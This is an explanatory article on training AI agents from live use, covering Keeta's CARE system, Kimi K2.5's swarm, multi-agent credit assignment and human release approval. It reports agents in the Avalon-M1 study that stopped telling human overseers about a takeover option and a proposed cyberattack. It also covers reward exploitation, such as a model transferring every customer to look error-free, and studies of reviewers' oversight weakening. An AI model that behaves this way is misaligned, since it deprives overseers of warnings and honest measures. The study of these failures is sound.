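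Programmers' sessions can contain confidential code, so training on live use also raises the question of whose data a company may use. In October 2026, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported on an internal inquiry connected with developing Grok Bot, a personal agent. The inquiry did not concern Composer's live training. However, training on sessions within hours leaves little time to catch data that should not be there. Removing that data's influence from the weights is harder than deleting a stored record and may require returning to an earlier checkpoint.

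On 30 November, Cursor became Grok Build. It kept the agent harness that had made it popular, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). Programmers' daily work can therefore still supply the kind of feedback that Composer learned from.

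## CARE: a customer-service agent that learns from its failures and needs human approval

Keeta, the overseas food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, trains its customer-service agent on a few hundred mistakes at a time, after software has investigated and corrected each one. Cursor, by contrast, turns its users' reactions into a reward and trains on as many of them as it can collect. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes Keeta's system. The agent handles missing items, late deliveries, refunds and cancellations in Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar.

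Keeta's agent originally ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The company wanted a smaller model of its own that would cost less and answer faster, and that it could update on its own schedule. It built the replacement, CARE-31B, from the open model Gemma-4-31B-IT. After the switch, GPT-5.4 would no longer produce new conversations for CARE-31B to copy, so CARE-31B had to be able to improve from its own conversations.

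Suppose a customer writes that dinner has not arrived, and the agent replies, without looking up the order, that the courier is on the way. Keeta's records list the order as delivered. Jiang and colleagues use a similar complaint to explain their tests.

### Cold start

Keeta first trained Gemma to imitate conversations that GPT-5.4 had handled. Software discarded conversations with language errors, invalid actions or claims that the records contradicted. It also balanced the mix of regions and complaint types, because one type made up 37.8% of an early sample. The software took only tone and phrasing from conversations with human support staff, and kept GPT-5.4's actions unchanged. Training took one pass through about 15,000 conversations.

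The resulting model passed 93.0% of simulated cases, compared with 79.0% for untrained Gemma. But 6.42% of its simulated conversations contained a confirmed failure, or "bad case", a higher rate than for untrained Gemma (5.59%) or GPT-5.4 (4.60%). Jiang and colleagues conclude that imitation taught the model to follow Keeta's procedures, but not to avoid errors that arise only when it acts on its own.

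### Finding failures in live conversations

CARE-31B then began serving some of Keeta's customers while GPT-5.4 served the rest. An external frontier model inspects CARE-31B's conversations around the clock. It receives the dialogue, tool results, order records and relevant policy, but not which version of the agent handled the conversation or whether another system has already marked it as bad, since either could bias its judgement.

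The inspection has four steps:

1. Screening gives each conversation a suspicion score and looks for specific evidence of a mistake. A low customer rating can raise the score but is not sufficient evidence.
2. Detailed analysis is expensive, so the system selects the most suspicious cases, some borderline ones, and a sample of rare or low-scoring ones that might reveal new kinds of failure.
3. An analyst model records what the customer wanted, what the agent did, and which rule it may have broken.
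4. A separate reviewer challenges that record. The system confirms a failure only if the reviewer agrees and the evidence is complete. Unclear cases never enter training.

For the missing dinner, the evidence is the agent's claim about the courier and the absence of any lookup before it.

The review also identifies cases where the agent seems to have failed but acted correctly. In one real conversation, a frustrated customer in Saudi Arabia asked about a refund, and the agent never gave its status and displayed an order from the wrong restaurant. The reviewer first rejected the analysis, then judged the agent's behaviour correct. The system had not identified an order, so the policy allowed the agent only to ask the customer to choose one, and the displayed order was a suggestion.

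### Deciding whether the model was at fault

In the next stage, failure attribution, the external model decides what caused the confirmed failure, since not every failure calls for training CARE-31B. The cause may be CARE-31B's decision, Keeta's written instructions, a tool or other part of the harness, the inspection itself, or a technical fault such as a timeout. Where possible, the external model replays the case and changes one of these at a time.

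If the order lookup works, the policy requires the agent to use it, and CARE-31B still repeats the mistake, the model is at fault. If the agent did look up the order but the tool wrongly returned "on the way", engineers should fix the tool, because training on this case would teach the model to work around the tool's fault.

Attribution has to separate the agent's mistakes from its tools' mistakes, which can be hard in real cases. Another customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for desserts from one restaurant, and the agent reported on a three-day-old order from a different restaurant. The wrong order appeared again even after the customer corrected the agent. The inspection confirmed a failure, but the tool that identifies orders had also returned the wrong order each time.

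Research on other agents suggests that the source of an error can be hard to find. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that maps how each step of a task uses information from earlier steps, then traces an error back to its source. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of films and a second agent overlooked an entry, so the final answer was five instead of six. The decisive error was the second agent's misreading of the table, although the mistake was visible in the final answer.

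At best, DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of failures on one benchmark and 80.3% on a selection from another benchmark, whose creators had planted the errors. Both results beat all seven existing methods tested. Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. When another system used DeFA's diagnoses to revise an agent's written skills, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when that system used its own.

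Keeta can replay cases and set aside unclear ones, which may make its attributions more reliable. However, Jiang and colleagues do not report how accurate the attributions are, and they acknowledge that errors at this stage carry over into training.

### Correcting the first wrong decision

When the model is at fault, software cuts the conversation just before the model's first wrong decision, in this example the claim about the courier. The later messages are not useful as training input, because a better reply would have led to a different conversation. If the first error came from a tool, the whole case goes to engineers, even if the model made mistakes afterwards.

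An external model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then writes the smallest adequate correction. For the missing dinner, this is a call to the order-lookup tool. The correction can't be "Our records show that your order was delivered", because the agent had not looked at the records, and training on that reply would teach it to state facts it has not looked up. A separate verifier checks, among other things, that the agent's model was at fault, that the correction fixes the problem and changes only this decision, and that it follows the policy in force at the time. The verifier rejects the correction if any check fails.

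CARE stores each failure with its original policy, so a training set mixes several policy versions. The policy is part of the model's input, and the model is meant to follow whichever version it receives. If the online shop trained its agent this way, the agent should follow a new refund period from the day it changes. Jiang and colleagues argue for this benefit but have not measured it. They also limit near-identical corrections so that a few common mistakes do not dominate training. For example, they keep at most five of the repetitive replies to upset customers. The latest update used 280 corrections.

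### How the model learns from itself

CARE-31B learns from these corrections through on-policy self-distillation, a close relative of SDPO. It uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher:

1. The student reads the conversation up to the point of the mistake and writes a new reply.
2. The teacher reads the same conversation, along with the diagnosis, the policy and the verified correction. It writes nothing, but at each point in the student's reply it calculates how likely each possible next token is.
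3. The training software compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer.

Only the teacher receives the diagnosis of what went wrong, and the student learns to behave as if it had received it too. The teacher is otherwise no more capable than the student was at the start, and its weights stay fixed throughout the update.

The training loss measures the gap between the two at each token:

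$$\ell = \max\left(0,\; \sum_{v} q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\right)$$

Here $v$ is a possible next token, $p(v)$ is the student's probability for it and $q(v)$ is the teacher's. The sum covers only the 32 tokens with the highest $q(v)$. This partial sum can be negative, in which case the loss is zero.

To simplify, suppose that the first token of the reply determines what the agent does, and that there are only three choices:

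| What the agent does | Student | Teacher | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 30% | 80% | 51% |
| Says the courier is on the way | 60% | 15% | 39% |
| Something else | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The loss is $0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.3} + 0.15\log\frac{0.15}{0.6} + 0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.1} \approx 0.54$. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) shows that training changes the student's internal score for each token in proportion to the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's. With a step size of 1, the student's probability of a lookup rises from 30% to 51%. When the diagnosis makes no difference to the next token, the two copies assign nearly the same probabilities, so the student barely changes.

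This is on-policy learning because the student trains on replies it has just written, but it is not reward-based RL, since the student gets no numerical score for the outcome of the conversation. Jiang and colleagues decided against using customer satisfaction as a reward because most customers leave no rating, and those who do may be rating a late courier or cold food. The team also considered rewards from a language-model judge too easy to exploit, and did not test RL for comparison.

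Robert and Qader review the method's use in mathematics, where the main known failure is collapse, a narrowing of the range of solutions that a model can produce. A teacher given too much information can worsen collapse and can teach shortcuts that rely on information the student won't have. Keeta's ban on using later facts in corrections addresses the problem of shortcuts.

It is less certain how much the diagnosis itself contributes. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems. It improved by 3.1 points when the teacher saw a polished solution, but also by 1.8 points when it saw no solution and by 1.7 when it saw the answer to a different problem. The teacher also had the advantage of a reasoning mode that was switched off while the student wrote its training answers. Without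 such a difference, a teacher with no extra information would initially agree with the student and have nothing to teach it. A better control for CARE would be to give the teacher the diagnosis of an unrelated complaint. Jiang and colleagues report no such test, so the value of accurate diagnoses is plausible but unmeasured.

### Tests before release

Each candidate takes a simulation test of 559 cases. Software generates the test from Keeta's policies, with cases for the points where a fact or action changes the right decision, and then freezes it. Keeta keeps the complaints used for training out of the test, but the test can include similar situations. A missing delivery might go as follows:

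1. The simulated order system lists the order as delivered. Neither the agent nor the simulated customer can see this yet.
2. The customer, played by a language model, writes that the order has not arrived.
3. The agent looks up the order, gets the result "delivered" and tells the customer.
4. Only then can the customer answer that nothing came.
5. The agent has to handle the disputed delivery as the policy requires.

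If an agent says the courier is on the way without checking, it never learns that the delivery is in dispute, and it is graded on that unchecked claim. To pass, an agent must take the required steps, do nothing prohibited and leave the order in the right state. A promised refund counts only if the simulated system carried it out. The shop's refund agent would fail a test like this, even though customers like its promises.

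The external inspector then checks the simulated conversations for bad cases. An agent can reach the right outcome and still produce a bad case, for example by switching languages or blaming the customer.

If the combined result is at least as good as the deployed version's, the candidate serves some real customers alongside GPT-5.4, and Keeta compares the share of four- and five-star ratings. A person must then approve the release. The previous version remains available for rollback.

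### Results over six versions

Keeta ran six versions between 30 July and 15 October 2026. V0 is the cold-start model, and five updates produced V1 to V5. The last column compares each version's satisfaction rate with GPT-5.4's in the same period.

| Version | Simulation accuracy | Bad cases | Combined score | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.80% | 4.60% | 96.10 | – |
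| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |

The bad-case rate fell by 69%, to less than half of GPT-5.4's. Simulation accuracy rose by only 1.1 points and remained below GPT-5.4's. Satisfaction was significantly lower with V0 than with GPT-5.4 (p = 0.03). It was higher with V5, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.47), so Jiang and colleagues conclude only that V5 and GPT-5.4 are at parity. V5's median reply was 27.7% faster than GPT-5.4's, and replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%, not counting research or additional staff.

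The agent did not improve on every measure with each update. V1 had a third fewer bad cases than V0, but while it was in service it trailed GPT-5.4 by 8.0 points in satisfaction. That result may be partly noise, because ratings were scarce in the early periods. Bad cases increased from V1 to V2, and simulation accuracy fell in V4 and V5. Jiang and colleagues do not say what score a version needed to pass the online comparison, but it evidently did not have to match GPT-5.4, because V1, V2 and V3 each became the starting point for the next update despite trailing it.

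The large fall in bad cases is also the result that depends most on the inspector, because the same inspection procedure selects failures for training and counts bad cases in the test. The training and test conversations are different, but a kind of mistake that the inspector cannot detect would be missing from both the training failures and the test count. Training could then remove the mistakes the inspector detects and leave the others. Simulation accuracy and customer ratings do not depend on the inspector, and they improved much less clearly. Jiang and colleagues have not reported how well the inspector agrees with human annotators in Keeta's different languages.

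V5 was also the best of four variants that the researchers compared on the same 559 cases, so its score may partly reflect luck, as with GUARD. Its bad-case rate comes from only 11 confirmed failures.

### How one score can hide a loss

The combined score, which decides whether a candidate can proceed to the online comparison, is the average of simulation accuracy and the percentage of conversations without a bad case:

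$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{simulation accuracy} + (100 - \text{bad-case rate})\right]$$

$$S_{V4} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[95.17 + (100 - 4.11)\right] = 95.53$$

$$S_{V5} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[94.10 + (100 - 1.97)\right] = 96.07$$

V5 therefore passed, even though it completed fewer simulated cases than V4. In a test of 559 cases, V5 failed about six more than V4 but had about twelve fewer bad cases. It could have failed another six and still matched V4's score.

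Jiang and colleagues chose a combined score so that a small loss on one measure would not block a larger gain on the other. But the two measures are not interchangeable. A failed simulation may mean that a customer did not get a refund or that the agent took a prohibited action. A bad case can be just as serious, or it can be a reply that lacks sympathy. The researchers state that pleasant language should never compensate for an invalid business action, but their combined score allows this. A separate minimum for simulation accuracy would have flagged V5 so that someone could decide whether the gain was worth the loss. The drop of six cases could be due to chance, and confirming such a small change would take a much larger test.

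### Why the other training methods collapsed

The combined score did catch much larger losses. Starting from V4, Jiang and colleagues trained on the same corrections with two other methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the corrected replies. The model became unstable and produced tool calls continuously, so it failed a preliminary check on a single case and never took the full test.
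- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer each correction to the original mistake. The model learned to transfer customers to human staff in its first reply. It passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, but its bad-case rate was 1.88%, slightly lower than V5's, because an agent that gives up at once has few opportunities to make mistakes. Its combined score was 56.61.

A test that counted only bad cases would have ranked the DPO model above V5.

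Jiang and colleagues think the problem came from training on fixed texts with little data. Both methods push the model towards exact wording written by someone else, and 280 examples do little to preserve its behaviour elsewhere. Self-distillation instead trains the model towards its own probabilities, changed mainly where the diagnosis matters. Supervised fine-tuning had been stable in the cold start, which used about fifty times as much data.

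This is good evidence that self-distillation is more stable on a small set of corrections. It does not rule out the other methods, because no run in the comparison mixed in older data. Airbnb did mix in older data when it trained its reply model on preferences.

Self-distillation did not always succeed either. One variant, which measured the gap between student and teacher in the opposite direction, had only 1.79% bad cases, but its simulation accuracy fell to 90.9%. It would not have passed because its combined score of 94.56 was lower than V4's.

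### When support staff supply the labels

Keeta uses an external model to find mistakes partly because its agent talks to customers directly. At Airbnb, support staff read each suggested reply before the customer does, so they can label mistakes as they work. Zhao and colleagues had each of the 40 staff in the Agent-in-the-Loop pilot label about 11 cases a day. Each kind of label typically took a minute or two.

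Labels made during the work matched what staff told customers more closely than labels made offline. The agreement score for document relevance was 0.923 during the work and 0.436 offline. Waiting until after the conversation made little difference to most labels, except when staff recorded what knowledge the system lacked. Agreement on that label was 76.5% during the conversation and 63.9% afterwards. Some of what a person knows about a case is evidently hard to reconstruct later. Keeta's inspector works only from records, so it has to leave a case unresolved if they lack the decisive evidence.

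Keeta's approach is easier to extend than Airbnb's. It runs day and night in several languages, while Airbnb's pilot covered only English and depended on staff having time to label. Zhao and colleagues warn that prolonged labelling could tire staff, and suggest rotating the task and scheduling breaks. Airbnb's staff decide what the model learns from, whereas people at Keeta mainly decide whether to release the result.

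### What the final approval adds

Jiang and colleagues call CARE human-on-the-loop. Engineers and policy owners repair faults outside the model, people may review unclear cases, and an "accountable owner" approves each release. The paper doesn't report what the owner reads, how long the decision takes, or whether anyone has refused a candidate that passed the tests.

An approver could catch problems that the combined score doesn't show. For V5, the approver could have read the newly failed simulations and checked whether customers were losing refunds. They might also notice strange agent behaviour that no test measures. But an approver who sees only that 96.07 is higher than 95.53 just repeats the software's comparison, so their approval establishes who is responsible but doesn't add another check.

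Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human checks also weaken with use. People tire of approving routine requests and tend to accept suggestions from automated systems. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose track of what the system is doing and lose the skill to judge it. The researchers' summary, "oversight degrades the overseer", builds on a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge argued that better automation leaves operators less prepared for the rare occasions when they have to intervene.

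Evidence from programming supports the concern about attention:

- Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review were 22% lower in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change.
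- Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among routine requests for permission. Only 13.6% refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 requests. Anthropic published the results in support of a feature that replaces most such requests, and the testers were not working on their own projects.
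- Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked AI agents less when they were short of time or confident in the AI. They often looked only at the visible result, and some did not notice at the time that they were paying less attention.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired and shows that asking for more approvals can make oversight worse, because a dangerous request is easier to miss among hundreds of harmless ones.

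Fatigue of this kind is unlikely at Keeta, which released five updates in about eight weeks. Anthropic's usage data also suggest that people take larger decisions more seriously. Users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's coding agent proposes, and a release decision is more like a plan than a single action. However, if Keeta released updates every five hours, as Cursor does, its reviewers would face more than 260 release decisions in eight weeks.

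The loss of skill doesn't depend on the number of approvals. As agents handle more complaints, fewer of Keeta's staff will have recently handled a disputed delivery, and the approver will rely more on reports from the external model. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts over many steps, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust.

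CARE's separation of evidence does help with another danger that Mitchell and colleagues describe. If a company trains an agent on human approvals, the agent can learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that tired people accept, which further weakens oversight. Keeta does not use approvals or customer ratings as training rewards. In its simulations, the order system records whether a refund happened, so the agent cannot pass with a persuasive reply if the refund is missing. These safeguards make the evidence more trustworthy, but they don't ensure that the approver studies it or can recognize what it leaves out.

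Mitchell and colleagues suggest several remedies that Keeta could adapt. The approver could read a sample of conversations and record a decision before seeing the combined score. The approver could also be someone who does not benefit from the cost savings, and could regularly handle complaints without AI to maintain their skills. Keeta could also plant known errors to test whether the approver notices them. The DPO model would be a suitable test case, because its bad-case rate looks excellent but its conversations reveal problems. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and a company could misuse the results to judge its reviewers' performance.

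## Training several agents together

Keeta trains a single model, so a correction changes only one set of weights. Other companies use multi-agent systems, in which several agents with separate roles or models work on one task or in one shared environment. Training these agents together with RL adds two problems. A single score for the finished work doesn't show which agent was responsible for it, and each agent has to learn while the others may be changing. Moonshot AI, which made the open model that Cursor used to build Composer 2 (Kimi K2.5), avoided both problems by training only one agent in the team.

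### How Kimi K2.5 learned to delegate

In Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm mode, an orchestrator splits a task into parts and creates subagents, which work on the parts at the same time and report back. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained the orchestrator with RL before release. The subagents ran on earlier checkpoints that were not updated during this training, which treated their reports as input to the orchestrator, like search results.

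Moonshot froze the subagents because the correctness of the final answer doesn't show which subagents did good work. It also expected training to be less stable if all the agents learned at once. The practice tasks, such as searching many independent sources or downloading many files, were too long for one agent to finish within its step limit. The prompts contained no instruction for the orchestrator to delegate.

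The reward has three parts:

$$R = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the share of subtasks that subagents complete. An example with invented scores shows why Moonshot added the two bonuses. Suppose each has a weight of 0.1 and the orchestrator is still bad at dividing work:

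| What the orchestrator does | Result only | With the bonus for subagents | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Creates subagents with pointless tasks and does the work itself | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Divides the work properly, but clumsily | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

If the orchestrator is rewarded only for the result, it learns to work alone and never gets enough practice at delegating. The Kimi Team calls this serial collapse. The bonus for subagents prevents it but makes creating pointless subagents the best choice. In the example, these subagents complete only 20% of their tasks, so the second bonus, which rewards completed tasks, makes proper delegation the best choice. An orchestrator could still exploit both bonuses by assigning trivial tasks that always succeed. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights of both bonuses to zero, so that only the result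 counted by the end of training.

Moonshot also limited the length of each attempt in "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the total is 31. Adding a fourth subagent with a five-step task doesn't change the total, but splitting the 30-step job evenly between two subagents reduces it to 16. The orchestrator therefore benefits from dividing the longest job but not from adding subagents elsewhere.

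### What the swarm achieved

The swarm outscored a single K2.5 agent on all three benchmarks that the Kimi Team used:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test of large tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached the same scores as a single agent in a third of the time or less, and sometimes in less than a quarter.

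The swarm's gain on BrowseComp is inflated because the single agent automatically failed any question that overfilled its context window. When the single agent could discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RL, which would require testing the same swarm with an untrained orchestrator. But accuracy rose steadily during training, which suggests that the orchestrator learned something useful.

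*SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test, raises doubts about how well K2.5 divides work. K2.5 kept more subagents running at once than any other model, but it did not save more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The number of subagents running does not show whether they are repeating each other's work or waiting for each other.

Moonshot has since released two successors, K2.6 and Kimi K3. K2.6, released in April 2026, raised the limit from 100 subagents to 300, and the swarm now runs on Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's user guide *Agent Swarm* still describes the method as training only the "coach" and freezing the "players".

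### Agent Lightning: turning a log into training examples

Moonshot designed its swarm and its training together. Most companies already have an agent system built with other tools and would have to rebuild it to train it that way. *Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from Microsoft Research that trains the models inside an existing system with almost no changes to its code.

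The framework uses the kind of log that engineers already keep for monitoring. One of the researchers' examples is an agent that answers questions from documents:

1. The user asks a question.
2. The model writes a search query.
3. A search tool returns passages.
4. The model reads the question and the passages and writes an answer.
5. A program scores the answer.

Agent Lightning extracts the input, output and reward for each call to the model. This run yields two training examples, one for the query and one for the answer. The search tool's results appear only in the second example's input. When several agents work together, Agent Lightning also records which model made each call, so developers can choose which agents to train. After training, the framework runs the system again with the updated model to collect new data.

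The program scores only the answer, so training needs another way to reward the query. Agent Lightning has a separate credit module that distributes the final score among the calls. Developers can also add rewards for intermediate events that the monitoring software records, such as whether a tool call succeeded. These rewards arrive sooner, but a query can run without errors and still return nothing useful, so an agent rewarded for every successful call may learn to make safe, uninformative ones.

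Luo and colleagues report steady improvement in writing database queries, answering questions from documents, and solving mathematics problems with tools. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, concludes from this work that separating the credit module from the system that runs the agents can matter as much as the credit rule. A program can check the answers to all three kinds of task, and the experiments did not involve live users.

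### Dividing one reward among three agents

Suppose a planner, a searcher and a writer prepare a report, and a program scores it 8 out of 10. If the usual score is 6, a shared reward credits each agent with the 2 extra points. Training then makes everything the agents did more likely, including any mistakes.

A difference reward instead estimates what each agent contributed. It is the team's result minus the result with that agent replaced by a default:

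$$D_i = G(\text{team}) - G(\text{team with agent } i \text{ replaced by a default})$$

The results might be:

| Agent replaced | Default | Team result with the default | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A standard list of questions | 7 | 8 − 7 = +1 |
| Searcher | The first page of ordinary search results | 3 | 8 − 3 = +5 |
| Writer | A template that lists the findings | 9 | 8 − 9 = −1 |

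The writer made the report worse, perhaps by leaving out something the searcher had found. The shared reward would have reinforced what the writer did, but the difference reward discourages it. An agent also can't raise its difference reward $D_i$ at the team's expense, because the second term doesn't depend on what the agent did. Any change in its behaviour that raises $D_i$ therefore raises the team's result by the same amount.

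The three rewards add up to 5, not 8, because the agents depend on each other and the defaults complete part of the task. Each reward also depends on the default chosen. If the searcher's default were to find nothing, the team might score 0 with that default, and the searcher would get all 8 points.

The third column requires three more runs, each a counterfactual that tests what would have happened if a default had replaced one agent. When the default replaces the planner, the searcher and writer have to work again from the new plan. A team of ten needs 11 runs per task, and more if results vary by chance. In live use, each task runs only once, as with Cursor's live requests. A company can replay the task if a program can score the result, much as Keeta replays failures to find their cause, but websites and records may have changed since the first run.

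Research also rarely assigns counterfactual credit to individual messages. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected 84 works on training teams and related topics. Of these, 23 assign credit to individual agents and two to individual messages. Only one of those two explicitly estimates what would have happened without a message.

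#### When a shared reward is enough

A shared reward can still work with enough data, because variation in teammates' work averages out. Suppose one of the writer's habits adds 1 point to a report's score, while differences in the rest of the team's work give the scores a standard deviation of 3. By the rule of thumb used for Cursor's A/B tests, detecting the habit's effect takes about $16 \times 3^2 / 1^2 = 144$ reports with the habit and 144 without. If difference rewards reduced the standard deviation to 1, about 16 of each would be enough, though each report would need an extra run.

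*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) relied on large amounts of data in this way. Its team of agents has a "CEO" and up to eight specialists, who communicate through a message board. They all use the same weights and differ only in their prompts and what they have read. Every agent's output receives the same credit, based on the team's total reward. The team attempts each task 16 times, and each update initially used 200 of these 16-attempt groups, or about 3,200 attempts. All the attempts ran in training environments, some for hours.

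### Why a teammate's update can undo what an agent learned

Assigning credit is one difficulty in live use. Another is that an agent learns which actions work with its current teammates, and updating a teammate can then make those actions wrong.

Suppose the searcher and the writer both check whether sources are out of date. A report scores 90 points if at least one agent checks and 70 if neither does. Each check subtracts 2 points because it takes time.

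| | Writer checks | Writer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher checks | 86 | 88 |
| Searcher doesn't check | 88 | 70 |

The team starts with a score of 86. The searcher trains on reports in which the writer always checked the sources, so it learns that skipping its own check raises the score to 88. The writer learns the same from reports in which the searcher always checked. The company tests each new version with the other agent's old version, and both pass with 88. It then releases both new versions, neither agent checks the sources, and the score falls to 70.

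The searcher's best choice depends on $q$, the probability that the writer checks. The searcher's expected score is $88 - 2q$ if it checks and $70 + 18q$ if it doesn't, so skipping the check gives the higher score only when $q$ is above 0.9. At the start $q$ is 1, so the searcher does better by skipping. Once the writer skips its check in more than a tenth of reports, the searcher does better by checking, even if its own weights haven't changed.

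Researchers call this a moving target, or non-stationarity. It means an agent's data can go out of date even if the agent hasn't changed, because on-policy data has to come from the current version of the whole team. PPO's correction doesn't solve this, because it doesn't account for changes in the agent's teammates.

### Thirty-two combinations

If five agents each have an old and a new version, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible teams. Testing each new version with four old teammates, plus the old team for comparison, covers six of them. None of these six teams includes two new versions, so testing them can't reveal the failure in the example. Running a 559-case test, as long as Keeta's, on all 32 teams would take 17,888 simulated cases.

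A better choice of six teams can pair every version of each agent with every version of every other agent. Software testers often use this method, and it would have caught the missing check. It can still miss a failure that appears only when three particular versions run together.

Mixed teams can also arise by accident. If a company updates its agents one at a time, a long task may start with the old planner and finish with the new writer. Rolling back one faulty agent creates another mixture, which may be untested.

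### Four remedies and the evidence for them

A company can freeze all but one agent. In the example, the searcher stops checking, the writer continues, and the team stays at 88. However, the frozen agents keep their faults, and the learning agent may adapt to those faults instead of exposing them. Moonshot's Kimi Team reported a large improvement when it trained one agent this way, but it didn't report a comparison with joint training, so the results don't show that this method works better.

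Agents can also take turns training. Once the searcher has stopped checking, the writer trains with the new searcher. Skipping its own check would now lower the score from 88 to 70, so the writer keeps checking. However, with five agents and five hours for each update, a round takes 25 hours, and the last update may make the first one obsolete. Neither Moonshot nor Zarov's team tested this approach. Moonshot came closest by training its orchestrator first with small subagents and then with larger ones, but it did this to save computing and did not measure the effect of the switch.

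Joint training in simulation lets all the agents change together before any customer sees them. If both agents skip the check during this training, the team scores 70, which discourages the combination. The most direct evidence comes from Zarov and colleagues, who found that the average score on 16 benchmarks kept out of training rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 updates. They also cite earlier work in which language models collaborated better when trained together than when trained separately.

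Releasing the team as one version leaves only two combinations of agents in service, the old team and the new one. The company tests the new team as a whole, lets long tasks finish with the team that started them, and rolls back all the agents together. But if the new team fails, the test doesn't identify which agent is responsible, and one bad update blocks four good ones. This remedy can be combined with any of the others. Avalon-M1's agents are always released together because they share one set of weights.

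| Remedy | What it leaves unsolved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze all but one agent | Faults in the frozen agents | Kimi K2.5, trained before release; no comparison with joint training |
| Update in turn | Slow; later updates can undo earlier ones | Neither Kimi K2.5 nor Avalon-M1 tested it |
| Train jointly in simulation | Differences between simulation and live use | Avalon-M1, in training environments and benchmarks |
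| Release as one version | Which agent caused a failure | Neither project compared it with separate releases |

#### How much the joint training helped

After training, Avalon-M1's team of nine scored higher than a single agent with the same weights on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and averaged 3.6 points higher across all 16. On hard mathematical proofs, the score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%. The team did worse on two of the three coding benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it scored 41.6% against the single agent's 48.3%.

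Much of the benefit came from doing more work, since a single agent that could produce as many tokens as the team achieved about four fifths of the gain. The researchers estimated that the single agent took roughly three times as long, so for this model the main advantage of a team was speed.

Two other models, which had not trained in this arrangement, scored lower as teams than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. That suggests a model has to learn to work in a team, or at least in this one. The models differed in other ways too, and Zarov and colleagues lacked the resources to train, for comparison, a single agent with the same computing power and tasks.

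### A side effect: agents stopped reporting to people

Zarov and colleagues also tested how the team of agents behaved when it came across something people ought to know about. They ran three scenarios at ten points during training, with 30 runs each time.

- In the takeover scenario, agents could revoke a human committee's control. None of the 2,400 agents did so. Early in training, at update 50, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector. From update 100 onwards, at most 7% of runs included a report to the inspector or a petition to the committee.
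- In the cyberattack scenario, other agents pressed the team to join an attack that would earn credit for an unsolvable task. None joined. The share of runs in which an agent told the human evaluators fell from 77% to 3% or less from update 150.
- In the whistleblowing scenario, at least 99% of engineer agents refused to sign a false safety report. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to about 37%, then recovered to 53% by the end, which was not a statistically significant change overall.

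The agents usually still recognized the problem in their reasoning. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded contact with anyone outside the team, but they did not test this. The study also had no comparison run with one agent trained alone on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether the shared reward caused the decline or any long RL run would have.

A company that repeatedly updates a team of agents may test only for refusals. Avalon-M1 would have scored very well on such tests throughout its training, even as people lost a source of warnings. A release gate could include scenarios that test reporting and require that reporting not fall from one version to the next.

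### Whole teams that learn from live use

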